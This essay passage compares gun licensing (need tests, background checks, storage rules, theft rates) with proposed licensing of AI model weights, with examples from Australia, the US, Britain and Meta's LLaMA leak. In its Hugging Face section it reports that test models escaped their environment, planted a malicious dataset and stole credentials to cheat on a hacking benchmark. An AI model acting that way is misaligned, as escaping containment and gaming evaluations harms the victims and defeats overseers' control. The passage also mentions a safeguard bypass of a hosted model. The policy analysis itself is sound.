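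One problem is that the state leaves the proof of need to organisations that gain from every new member. The SSAA had about 30,000 members in 1996, the year of the agreement, and has about 220,000 now. Predavec and colleagues estimate its yearly revenue at about A$48 million by scaling up the accounts of the Victorian branch, the only one that publishes them. The association spends about 4% of its income on lobbying and research. So the need test, which governments adopted to limit gun ownership, has helped to fund a lobby against gun control.

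The same thing could easily happen with weights. If a legislature accepted membership of a "responsible AI research association" as proof of need, somebody would found one that applicants could probably join from home.

### Who judges the reason

If a government wants more than a membership card as proof of need, an official has to decide whether the applicant's reason is good enough. The United States Supreme Court struck down such a rule in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). New York required "proper cause" for an unrestricted licence to carry a concealed handgun in public, which its courts had interpreted as a special need for self-protection, beyond that of the general community. Living or working in a dangerous area was not enough. The court held, six to three, that the Second Amendment protects ordinary citizens who carry a handgun in public for self-defence,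 and that a state may not make them prove a special need first.

The court's majority said that its reasoning did not threaten licensing in the 43 states that must issue a permit to anyone who meets set conditions, such as a background check or a training course. Those states use what it called "narrow, objective, and definite standards", although it left room to challenge long delays and very high fees. An American legislature can therefore require gun owners to pass a test, but it can't require them to justify wanting to carry a gun. New York replaced the rule with a list of conditions that includes "good moral character", so officials there still exercise judgement, but now about the applicant instead of their reason for carrying a gun.

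*Bruen* concerns arms, and it would reach model weights only if the courts accepted Open Source Defense's argument that AI deserves Second Amendment protection. But even if the Constitution allowed it, New York's rule would be weak, because a vague standard makes the result depend on which official reads the form. In England and Wales, where the courts have no such objection to need tests, 38 police units handle gun licences. After leading an official inspection, Freeman (2026) reported in *It's time to end the postcode lottery of firearms licensing* that the system was neither clear nor consistent, and called for one national authority. The inspectorate counted at least 39 people murdered with legally held guns in the ten years to March 2025, according to Police Professional's *Firearms licensing system 'not fit for purpose', inspectorate says* (2026). The inspectorate's criticism covers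 the whole licensing decision, including character checks, and the British Association for Shooting and Conservation says its case for change lacks evidence.

A need test that accepts simple proof, such as a club card, treats applicants alike but is easy to pass with a false reason, while one that relies on an official's close judgement is harder to fool but can be arbitrary. The best rules require facts that an official can check and that take real effort to fake, even though those facts don't reveal a person's motives. For example, Western Australia requires six shooting competitions a year, and Germany requires a year of club shooting before the first gun.

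Requiring applicants for weights to show "a legitimate research purpose" would be as vague as requiring "proper cause". A better rule would require either the contract or statute that forbids the applicant to send data outside, or a research plan with experiments that can't be done through the host's interface.

### Who needs a copy when hosted access exists?

Most users of AI could not show that they need the weights themselves, even under a generous test, because hosted access does everything they want. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which uses both open and closed models, lists the exceptions it meets in practice in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). They include work on legally privileged or classified material that can't leave the building, research that others must be able to reproduce, and cases where a court or regulator will want a full record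 of how the user got an answer.

Confidential data is the most common reason for wanting the weights and probably the easiest to abuse, since nearly every business has some. Many firms already keep their email and accounts on other companies' computers under contract, so applicants should have to explain why their data is different. They should also have to show why they need that particular type of model, as Australia requires for guns outside Category A. A hospital that summarises patient notes may have to keep them on its own machines, but it probably doesn't need a model that can also find flaws in a power company's software. It could use a weaker model that falls below the licensing threshold.

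Applicants who need to work offline have a stronger case, because hosted access is impossible on a submarine or at a site with no reliable connection. There would be few of them, and an inspector could verify their circumstances.

Researchers who study a model's internals have a strong case for needing the weights, because hosted access often returns little besides the model's answers. To learn how the model produces those answers, they have to read the numbers that pass between its layers, or change some weights and see what happens. A host could let outsiders run such experiments on its own machines without releasing the file, and a strict authority might insist on that. But the host would then decide which experiments to allow, which is awkward if the researcher is looking for faults in the host's product.

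Scott Alexander sees independence from the supplier as the advantage of open weights. Under the British formula, this is closer to a desire than a need, since anybody could claim it. The same is true of saving money. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, lists lower prices as one of three good reasons why American companies choose Chinese open-weight models, but a licensing authority that followed the British rule on bulk ammunition would not accept that reason.

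Some reasons for possessing a gun or a model don't require it to work. Under NSW Police's *Licence Categories & Genuine Reason Table*, gun collectors must make their firearms inoperable, temporarily or permanently depending on the type. Similarly, an archive preserving an old model could keep an encrypted copy while someone else held the key.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Applicants might also need the weights themselves for security work that hosted models refuse. The best evidence for this comes from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agent planted a malicious dataset that let it run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

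According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff next gave the log to leading hosted models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the analysis because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, and none of the passwords in the log left the company.

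The intrusion turned out to come from some of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had reduced their refusals to test them on a hacking benchmark, and they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat. Mishcon de Reya points out that keeping the weights closed did not prevent this, and that Hugging Face had less access to capable tools than its attacker.

This shows that hosted safeguards can fail a legitimate user when the need is most urgent. It is weaker evidence that defenders must hold the weights, since a provider could relax its safeguards for security teams vetted in advance. Hugging Face itself says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But even with vetting, keeping the stolen passwords in house would have required a local copy.

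Nobody can apply for a licence in the middle of an intrusion, and Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready beforehand. A company that follows this advice holds the weights in case somebody attacks it, which is very close to keeping a gun for self-defence. Australia does not accept self-defence as a reason for owning a gun because everyone could give it, and nearly every organisation with a computer network could give the same reason for holding weights. An authority would have to limit the claim to applicants with a real security team, or to firms that handle intrusions for others, or almost any organisation could qualify.

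### Selection by purpose without handing over a copy

Anthropic already runs something like a need test. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release and offered it through Project Glasswing to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Uren's newsletter mentions a similar programme at OpenAI named Daybreak. Glasswing participants get hosted access, and Anthropic keeps the weights.

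Glasswing separates the need to use a model's dangerous ability from the need to possess its weights, which the gun comparison tends to treat as one. A hunter has to have a rifle with him to fire it, but a security team that needs a dangerous ability usually doesn't need the weights. A legislature could therefore offer most applicants a supervised account and reserve copies of the weights for the few whom an account can't serve. Mishcon de Reya argues for a similar system, with levels of access that carry real accountability.

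Glasswing's weakness as a model for public policy is that a company chooses who gets access. If the police in Britain revoke someone's firearm certificate, that person is told why and can appeal to a court, but a security firm that Anthropic leaves out has no comparable right. Hosted access also leaves customers dependent on the supplier, so it can't satisfy anyone who wants a copy in order to be independent.

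### Does the test favour large companies?

Critics call Anthropic's proposals on open-weight models regulatory capture, meaning rules that burden small competitors more than the large firms that asked for them. Anthropic doesn't propose a need test, but it wants safety testing for models above a threshold of ability, with smaller developers exempt. Mishcon de Reya thinks this is the right structure, but doesn't think AI laboratories should set the thresholds alone.

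The exemption would not answer the same objection to a need test, because it protects small firms that make weak models, while a need test would burden small firms and individuals who want to hold strong ones. A bank has lawyers to write the application, confidential data to cite in it, and a security department for the inspector to visit. A student or a two-person start-up may have a good idea but no evidence for it yet. Applicants would also have to show that hosted access won't do, so those the authority refused would remain customers of the companies that sell it. Those companies would have the same reason to lobby for a strict test as Australian gun clubs have to lobby for compulsory membership.

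The reply is that fewer holders mean fewer chances of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one copy escapes that year is then as follows.

| Licensed holders | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 1,000 | almost certain | almost certain |

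A test that cut the number of holders from 10,000 to 1,000 would refuse thousands of people and achieve almost nothing. Cutting it to ten would make a real difference, at least for a year or two. Australia's experience suggests that a test which accepts common reasons on easy proof won't produce numbers that small, and a test with a general exception for confidential data or self-defence certainly wouldn't. A need test for weights is therefore worth having only if it is very strict, and a very strict test favours large companies most. That could be acceptable for a model that gave real help with a biological weapon, but hardly for one whose main danger is better phishing emails.

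A strict test would also rule out open release of the models it covered, because once anyone can download the weights, the law can no longer limit who holds them. Hugging Face could use GLM 5.2 at short notice because Z.ai had released the weights publicly. If the law had reserved that model for licence holders, the company would have had to foresee the attack and persuade an official of the danger before it happened.

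## Can background checks pick out the dangerous applicants?

A need test examines the reason an applicant gives for wanting a gun, and someone planning a murder can give a good one. Licensing systems therefore also examine the applicant. The largest such check, the American one, relies on records alone. Other countries also interview applicants and consult referees and doctors.

### A search through three databases

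Someone buying a gun from a licensed American dealer fills in a federal form with his name, date of birth and address, answers questions that could rule him out, and shows photo identification. The dealer contacts the FBI, or in some states a state agency, which runs the details through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS). *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that NICS can search about 83 million criminal-history records, 7 million records such as arrest warrants and protection orders, and 25 million records of barred people who usually don't appear in the other two databases, such as those committed to a mental institution.

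If the buyer matches no record, the dealer gets a "proceed" response, usually within minutes. If something matches, an examiner looks into it and tells the dealer to proceed, refuse or wait. The examiner decides only whether the buyer is in a group the law bars, such as people convicted of felonies or domestic violence, fugitives and unlawful drug users, and nobody asks the buyer's family or doctor whether he seems dangerous.

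The FBI's system processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*, and Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for August 2026* (2026) gives 1.92 million for that month. There are fewer would-be buyers than checks, partly because Kentucky and Illinois keep rechecking people who already hold permits. Davis and colleagues count only applications to buy a gun or get a permit. There were 22.4 million in 2021, and the authorities refused about 371,000 of them, or 1.7%. More recent figures cover only the checks the FBI runs itself. *Background Check Procedures*, a guide by the gun-control group Giffords, puts the FBI's refusals at about 100,000 in 2025.

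State agencies refused 4.4% of applications for purchase permits in 2021, compared with 1.7% in their instant checks at the point of sale. The permit refusal rate varied widely between states, so the higher average may not mean that permit offices check more thoroughly. Illinois refused 9.2% and Connecticut 0.1% (57 of 47,231 people). Town police in Connecticut may have turned others away before the state saw their applications. Even so, refusals on that scale could hardly produce the 28% fall in gun homicide that McCourt and colleagues credited to the state's permit law. If the law reduces gun homicide, it probably does so mainly through its effect on people who never apply.

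### Three days and a wrong telephone number

A dealer who has received no answer on a background check after three business days may usually hand over the gun. Congress wrote the rule so that a slow check could not block a lawful sale.

On 11 April 2015 Dylann Roof tried to buy a handgun at a shop in West Columbia, South Carolina. The FBI examiner found a 1 March arrest on a felony drug charge but no conviction, which was not enough to refuse him. His record wrongly named the Lexington County sheriff as the arresting authority, according to Michigan Public (2015), and the sheriff's office told the examiner that the case wasn't theirs. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Columbia city police held the arrest report, but the FBI's contact list had them under a neighbouring county, and the examiner never reached them. The report included Roof's admission that he had possessed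 the drugs, which should have barred the sale. The dealer, having heard nothing, completed the sale on 16 April, the television station ABC11 reported. Two months later Roof murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

The check nearly stopped him, but for a reason that had little to do with the danger he posed. No database recorded that he was a white supremacist planning a massacre. A records check can catch a future killer only if he has also done something that legally disqualifies him and that is on file.

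Late answers are still common. According to Giffords, the FBI could not settle 258,608 checks within three business days in 2025. It later asked the federal firearms agency, ATF, to recover guns from at least 2,232 buyers who should not have received them. The number of barred buyers who received guns is probably higher, because the FBI reported no final answer for almost 74% of the late checks. If barred buyers were as common among those checks as among the resolved ones, the total would be about 8,600, but nobody knows whether they were.

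Florida, Colorado, Oregon and Utah have dropped the deadline, so dealers there must wait until the check clears. Walmart follows the same policy voluntarily. A licence for weights should also require the check to clear, because the authority could not reliably take back a file after approving an applicant by mistake. An understaffed office could then keep applicants waiting indefinitely, but letting them go to a judge after a deadline would deal with that better than giving them the weights.

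### The record that nobody sent

In 2012 an American court-martial convicted an airman, Devin Kelley, of assaulting his wife and stepson. The conviction barred him from having guns, but the Air Force failed to send his fingerprints or the record of his conviction to the FBI. He passed the background check and bought several guns from dealers. In November 2017 he used one of them to kill 26 people, including an unborn child, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas.

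Congress responded in 2018 with a law that presses federal agencies to report their records, but it can't compel the states to do so. Giffords' *NICS & Reporting Procedures* cites a 2020 survey in which only 23 states had recorded an outcome for at least 80% of their felony charges. When the outcome is missing, an examiner sees only an arrest and has to phone a courthouse to learn how the case ended, as in Charleston. Since 2022 the FBI has also had to ask local police and state juvenile and mental health offices about buyers under 21. By September 2024 this had led to nearly 900 refusals, so those offices did hold useful information.

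A background check for model weights would have few records to use. Few people have convictions for hacking, and fewer still for trying to make a pathogen. The best evidence that somebody wants to misuse a model is probably in the private logs of AI companies, which close accounts for misuse. But a user can then open an account with another company, often under a different name. Anthropic offered in June 2026 to notify the government of significant misuse patterns, but a licensing office would need the names of the people responsible, and the companies often don't know them.

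### Interviews, referees and doctors

New Zealand's system was much more personal than the American one. Police visited applicants at home and interviewed two referees, one of whom was normally a spouse or close relative. In 2017 an Australian living in Dunedin applied. His sister lived in Australia, so the police instead accepted as referees a friend he knew mainly from online gaming and the friend's parent. The applicant got the licence, and in March 2019 he killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch.

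The Royal Commission that investigated the 2019 Christchurch attack concluded that the police had not run the licensing system to the required standard. The attacker's family knew that he held far-right views, so a careful interview with a relative might have raised a doubt and stopped him. It is uncertain whether it would have, since he had no criminal record and the Commission thought that the authorities could have discovered his plan only by chance.

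Police in Plymouth, in south-west England, returned a shotgun to a man they knew had been violent. They took away Jake Davison's gun and certificate after he assaulted two teenagers in a park in 2020, but gave both back in July 2021, after he had completed a course for offenders. Five weeks later he killed five people in the Keyham district and then himself. In 2023 the inquest jury found serious failures in the force's licensing unit, including poor training and too little scrutiny of decisions. Davison's doctor had not given the police a medical opinion when he first applied, because nothing required it. Government guidance now tells forces in England and Wales not to grant a certificate without medical information.

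Austria requires handgun buyers to pass a psychological test. The 21-year-old who killed ten people at his old school in Graz in June 2025 had passed it. The army had earlier rejected him for military service as psychologically unfit, but the law did not let it tell the office that licensed his gun. Austria has since raised the minimum age for handguns, tightened the test and given the licensing authorities access to the army's findings.

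In Charleston, Sutherland Springs, Plymouth and Graz, some public body already knew a fact that should have kept the gunman from having a gun, or at least prompted questions. Passing that fact to whoever approves the gun is an administrative job, and a much easier one than judging an applicant's character in an interview. But such facts look more significant in hindsight. Most people whom an army rejects never hurt anybody, and in June 2025 the Graz gunman's rejection would have looked like thousands of others. Inquiries also study only the licences that ended in disaster, so they miss any would-be murderer who gave up after the police refused him a licence.

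### Bondi and the applicant's family

On 14 December 2025, according to the police, a father and son shot dead 15 people at a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police killed the father at the scene and later charged the son with murder. The father had a gun licence and six registered guns. Australia's domestic intelligence agency had looked into the son in 2019 because of his associates and concluded that he posed no continuing threat.

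A check on the father's own record would have found little. To refuse him, the licensing office would have needed to know about the agency's inquiry into his son six years earlier and to count it against him, even though the agency had found no threat. A rule broad enough to do that would also refuse many other applicants because of one troublesome relative.

New South Wales passed new laws within two weeks of the attack. Besides requiring club membership, they limit most owners to four guns and cut licence terms from five years to two. In January 2026 the federal parliament approved a national gun buyback and allowed checks on gun applicants to use intelligence held by federal agencies. The states still issue the licences, so the value of the intelligence depends on how their police use it. A royal commission on antisemitism, which also covers the attack, is due to deliver its final report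 by 14 December 2026.

How well background checks work depends heavily on how thoroughly officials carry them out, as Brazil's experience shows. The army licensed the country's hunters, sport shooters and gun collectors, whose numbers grew several-fold after President Jair Bolsonaro loosened the rules in 2019. Auditors from the federal audit court later compared the licence holders with justice records. They found more than 5,000 people serving criminal sentences who had obtained, renewed or kept a licence between 2019 and 2022, and more than 2,000 with outstanding arrest warrants. The army had relied heavily on certificates supplied by the applicants. The Federal Police have since taken over the licensing. An outside body could compare any office's licence holders with justice records every year, for guns or for model weights, at little cost.

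### A million applicants and ten attackers

Suppose a million people apply for a licence and ten of them will carry out an attack. If the licensing office uses a test that catches half the attackers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will stop five attackers and refuse about 50,000 other applicants, or 10,000 for each attacker it stops.

That assumption is generous, because no existing test picks out half of all future mass murderers. The problem is mostly that attackers are so rare, as the other rows of the table show.

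| Case (a million applicants) | Dangerous applicants stopped | Harmless applicants refused | Harmless refusals for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attackers; test flags 5% of the harmless | 5 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 attackers; test flags 0.1% of the harmless | 5 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10 attackers; those flagged in the first case get an interview, which catches four attackers in five and clears 95% of the harmless | 4 | 2,500 | 625 |
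| 10,000 people who will commit some violent crime; test flags 5% of the harmless | 5,000 | 49,500 | 10 |

The last row helps explain why the same check can be useful against ordinary violence but nearly useless for finding a terrorist. Past convictions are a fair guide to who will commit the assaults and domestic killings that make up much of gun crime, and those crimes are common enough for the false alarms to be tolerable. States that license handgun buyers have a lower rate of fatal mass shootings, and the arithmetic also suggests that this is more because applying takes effort and exposes applicants to scrutiny than because the checks accurately pick out the dangerous ones.

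The interview in the third row cuts wrongful refusals by 95%, and the office needs to interview only about 50,000 people instead of a million. But the calculation assumes that the interview makes different mistakes from the first test. If both rely on the same conviction, the interview adds very little. The Christchurch attacker would probably never have reached such an interview, because he had no record that would have flagged him.

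Whether 10,000 wrongful refusals are too many depends on how much harm a refusal does compared with an attack. A refused target shooter loses his sport, while a refused applicant for model weights can usually still use a hosted model. If the attack might be an epidemic, even a very inaccurate test could be worth using, provided that the attackers it stopped couldn't get a leaked copy of the weights.

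### Checks after the licence is granted

A background check at application can't detect disqualifying events that happen later. Renewal checks can, but only after a delay. If such an event is equally likely at any point in a five-year licence, the renewal check finds it two and a half years late on average. With a two-year licence, as in New South Wales, the average delay is one year. Continuous checks cut it to days if the records are up to date. Illinois requires its State Police to monitor the relevant databases for as long as someone holds a gun licence, which is one reason the state runs so many NICS checks.

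Without such monitoring, a permit can let its holder avoid a background check they would now fail. Federal law lets holders of certain state permits buy guns for up to five years without a new check. Giffords points out that a holder who commits a disqualifying crime can keep buying guns if the state is slow to revoke the permit.

Monitoring finds only what somebody records, and acting on it still takes judgement. The police had nothing new to find about the Christchurch attacker in the 16 months between when he got his licence and the attack. In Plymouth, the police noticed an assault by the future attacker and took his gun, but an official later gave it back.

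### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States has tried to screen an AI model's users by nationality, and the attempt lasted less than three weeks. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

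The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence without making a public rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using those grounds against every foreigner.

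Using a hosted model probably doesn't count as an export either. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to his home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. BIS had also issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. The government could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because users can distil a model by training another on its answers. The Harvard essay considers this argument weak, because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the ban on releases to foreigners doesn't cover that version. One customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

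These objections mostly don't apply to a licence to hold weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says weights are the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. He adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on weights would affect employees who handle the file and are neither citizens nor permanent residents, but not ordinary users.

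The two sides disagree about why the order was necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed minor flaws that several weaker models could also find. It also tested Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China that no order to Anthropic could affect. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own view of the risk. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Anthropic's account includes more technical detail, but Anthropic also had the most to lose.

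On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

Even a gun dealer, who sees the buyer and a photo ID, has no federal system for checking that the ID is genuine. An AI company with millions of customers often has little more than an email address and a payment method for each. A law that makes access depend on identity will therefore fail from its first day unless identity checks are already in place. Download sites for open-weight models would need these checks too, since many downloads require no account.

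Nationality was also a crude test of danger. It refused about 96% of the world's population and passed every American. A foreign intelligence service could get around it with one American accomplice, while Anthropic's foreign researchers could not use the model they were supposed to make safer. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. That is an overstatement, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. But it still covered enough of them that the government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks later.

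### When the applicant is an organisation

The letter of 26 June named trusted organisations and exempted their foreign employees too. The government then considered whether it trusted the employer, rather than who each user was. A possession licence for powerful weights would probably work the same way, with a few hundred companies, universities and agencies as licensees. Officials could examine that many organisations properly. But individual employees could be tempted or blackmailed into copying a file, and vetting them would mostly fall to the licensees' personnel departments.

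Until 2016, people in the United States could acquire a machine gun or silencer through a company or family trust without having to give fingerprints or pass an individual check. ATF then changed the rule so that everyone with power over the company's or trust's guns must do both. The rules for ordinary gun shops are looser. The owner needs a federal licence, but federal law doesn't require background checks on the sales staff.

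Vetting staff has the same problem as vetting the public, and limiting how many people have access would prevent far more thefts. Suppose that 300 organisations hold the weights, that each lets 200 people copy them, and that one person in 10,000 would steal or sell a copy in a given year. Those 60,000 people would commit six thefts a year. The test from the earlier example would cut that to three and bar about 3,000 harmless employees. If each organisation instead gave access to only ten people, the 3,000 people with access would commit about one theft every three years without any test. Adding the test would halve that rate and bar only 150 harmless employees.

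Contractors deserve the same scrutiny as staff, but experience with government secrets suggests that even thorough scrutiny guarantees little. Edward Snowden, who copied a huge number of files from the National Security Agency in 2013, was a contractor with a top-secret clearance. The Justice Department later claimed that USIS, the private firm that had done his most recent background investigation, had passed off at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete. USIS made money by finishing cases, much as Australian gun clubs make money by signing up members. A licensed AI company would have a similar reason to clear an engineer it badly wanted to hire.

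An organisation's owners can also change while its licence stays in force. An American gun dealer whose company comes under new control has 30 days to tell ATF. That would be too late for weights, because the new owners could copy them on the first day. The authority would have to approve the buyer before the sale. Bankruptcy is harder to handle, because a court may want to sell the weights to the highest bidder, and the staff who knew where every copy was may already have left.

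## Do licensed holders keep what they hold secure?

A gun owner who passes every check can still have their guns stolen by a burglar or taken by a teenager in the house. Many licensing systems therefore set rules for how holders store their guns, and some include inspections by an officer.

### Cabinets and visits

In Britain, every firearm and shotgun certificate requires the holder to keep the guns where unauthorised people can't get at them, as far as reasonably practicable. Most owners use a steel cabinet bolted to a wall, though the certificate doesn't specify a type of lock. Police normally visit the home before granting a first certificate. They may also visit unannounced if they have a specific concern, but the owner doesn't have to let them in without a warrant.

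Australia's National Firearms Agreement is more specific. Owners must keep ordinary rifles and shotguns in a locked hardwood or steel container, fixed to the building if it weighs less than 150 kilograms. Handguns and the more restricted long guns need a steel safe, and ammunition must be locked up separately. In New Zealand, police inspect storage before they issue a licence, and a 2020 law allowed them to inspect it again later, with seven days' notice for ordinary guns. That gives holders time to correct poor storage before the inspection.

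In March 2009, Germany required gun owners to store their guns securely but did not routinely check that they did. That month, a 17-year-old killed 15 people in and around Winnenden, and then himself, with a pistol that his father, a licensed sport shooter, had kept in the bedroom. The father's other guns were in a safe. Parliament responded by letting officials inspect gun storage without prior suspicion.

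### Children and loaded guns

The United States has no general federal rule on how private owners store guns. Many states have child-access prevention laws, which punish an adult who leaves a gun within a child's reach. The Trace (2020) counted 29, plus Washington, D.C. In some of these states an owner commits an offence only if a child gets hold of the gun, but Massachusetts can charge an owner if a child could have done so.

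RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gave its top grade for evidence to the finding that child-access prevention laws reduce firearm homicides and self-injuries among young people. According to Napoletano, the 2026 edition of RAND's review keeps that grade and also applies it to accidental shootings, and the results are clearest for laws that penalise careless storage itself.

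It is less clear how the laws achieve this. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,264 gun owners and found that nearly a third kept at least one gun loaded and unlocked. After adjusting for differences between owners, it found safer storage only in the states with the strictest laws. Perhaps the laws mainly change what parents of teenagers do, which would be harder to detect in a survey of all owners. In *Firearm Storage Behaviors*, a survey of eight states in 2021 and 2022, between 25% and 41% of people with both a child and a loaded gun at home said that a loaded gun was unlocked.

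A cheap gun lock can save a child's life because the child usually has no tools, little time and no plan. Someone who wants to steal a company's model weights may have tools, time and a plan, so the success of gun storage laws in protecting children is weak evidence about whether storage rules would stop a deliberate theft.

### How many guns thieves take

American police recorded 1,062,970 guns as stolen between 2019 and 2023, according to ATF's *Firearm Thefts and Losses Updates and New Analysis* (January 2025). Of these, 95% were stolen from private owners, or about 203,000 a year. Victims report only about three-quarters of such thefts, according to ATF's *Firearm Thefts* (2023), so the true figure is probably nearer 270,000. *Household firearm ownership, firearm storage, and healthcare engagement* (Testa, Patel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of guns in the country at 300 to 400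 million, so thieves take somewhat less than 0.1% of them a year.

The Australia Institute, a think tank, puts thefts in Australia at more than 2,000 guns a year out of over four million registered, or about 0.05%. Theft rates in Australia and the United States differ less than the two countries' storage laws do. The laws may still reduce theft, because the countries also differ in burglary rates, in the reporting of thefts and in the guns people own. Three-quarters of the guns stolen from private owners in the United States are pistols, which relatively few Australians are allowed to own.

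Comparing American owners with each other gives better evidence that storage matters. *Gun theft from private citizens in the US 2020–2024* (Hemenway, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.4% of owners had a gun stolen in five years, down from 2.4% in the team's 2015 survey. The figure was 2.3% for owners who kept a gun loaded and unlocked, and 0.6% for those who kept every gun locked and unloaded. These numbers are rough, because only 47 owners in the sample had a gun stolen. Owners also reported how they store guns now, not how they stored the stolen one. And those who leave a pistol in a bedside drawer may also be more likely to carry a gun and leave it in the car, which could explain some of the difference.

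Licensed dealers have stricter duties than private owners and must report any theft or loss within 48 hours of discovering it. According to ATF, they reported 5.6 thefts and 7.5 losses per 1,000 dealers in 2023. A loss means that the dealer's records show a gun arriving but the dealer can't say where it went. Dealers reported 9,479 guns lost and 5,755 stolen, so poor bookkeeping accounted for more missing guns than theft did, unless some of the losses were thefts by staff. Reported losses dropped in 2020 and 2021, when ATF carried out fewer inspections, which suggests that dealers discover many losses only when an inspector counts the stock.

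An inspector who counted a company's files would not notice a theft of weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Police recovered about 30% of the guns that private owners reported stolen in those five years. Recovering stolen weights would help less than recovering a gun, because any other copies would still be in circulation.

### One leak among many holders

One leaked copy of a model's weights can supply everyone, so a licensing authority has to care more about the chance that any one holder fails to keep them secure than about how secure the average holder is.

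That chance is easy to work out. Call the yearly chance that a given holder leaks *p*. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − *p*, and if the holders are independent of each other, the chance that none of *n* holders leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and 200 holders, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To keep that chance below 5% with 200 holders, *p* has to be below 1 − 0.95^(1/200), which is about 0.026%, or one leak per holder about every 3,900 years.

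Nobody knows the value of *p* for model weights, but the gun figures give some idea of how well ordinary licensed businesses and ordinary owners secure what they hold.

| Yearly chance per holder | Basis | At least one leak, 10 holders | At least one leak, 200 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Illustration | 10% | 87% |
| 0.56% | Thefts from US gun dealers, 2023 | 5% | 67% |
| 0.28% | Thefts from US gun owners, a fifth of the five-year figure | 3% | 43% |
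| 0.026% | What 200 holders would need | 0.3% | 5% |

The dealers' row slightly overstates the risk because some dealers reported more than one theft. Even so, 200 holders would have to be about 20 times as secure as American gun dealers. AI companies can spend far more on security than a pawnshop can, but they also attract more capable thieves.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but they may not be. Many holders would keep their copies with the same few cloud companies and run the same software, so their security would tend to fail together. For a given *p*, this makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula suggests. If all 200 copies sat on one system with a 1% chance of a breach, the chance of a leak would be 1%, not 87%. But a flaw that exposes all 200 copies is worth more to a thief, who will work harder to find it, so *p* may be higher.

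Some holders are also less secure than others, and a thief can choose among them. If 199 of the 200 holders were perfectly secure and the last had a 5% chance of a leak, the overall chance of a leak would be 5%, all of it from that one holder. An authority would therefore gain more from inspecting its worst holders, or revoking their licences, than from making good holders slightly more secure.

If open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, a leak gives the public only what it would have had six months later. Protecting weights for six months instead of a year reduces the 87% to about 63%. A law that also stopped companies from publishing the strongest weights would widen the gap, so licence holders would have to keep their copies safe for longer.

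### LLaMA, 2023

Meta tried something close to a licence in early 2023. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of four models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights each. It didn't publish the weights, but researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and industry laboratories could apply for them through a form, and Meta decided case by case. Approved applicants had to accept terms that limited the models to non-commercial research and forbade passing them on. So the scheme had a check on the applicant and a need test of sorts, but Meta had no control over the files once somebody had downloaded them.

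On 3 March, a week after the announcement, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent link to the weights. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. Copies soon appeared elsewhere. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that offered the files or tools for fetching them, but the torrent kept working. The leaker's name has never become public.

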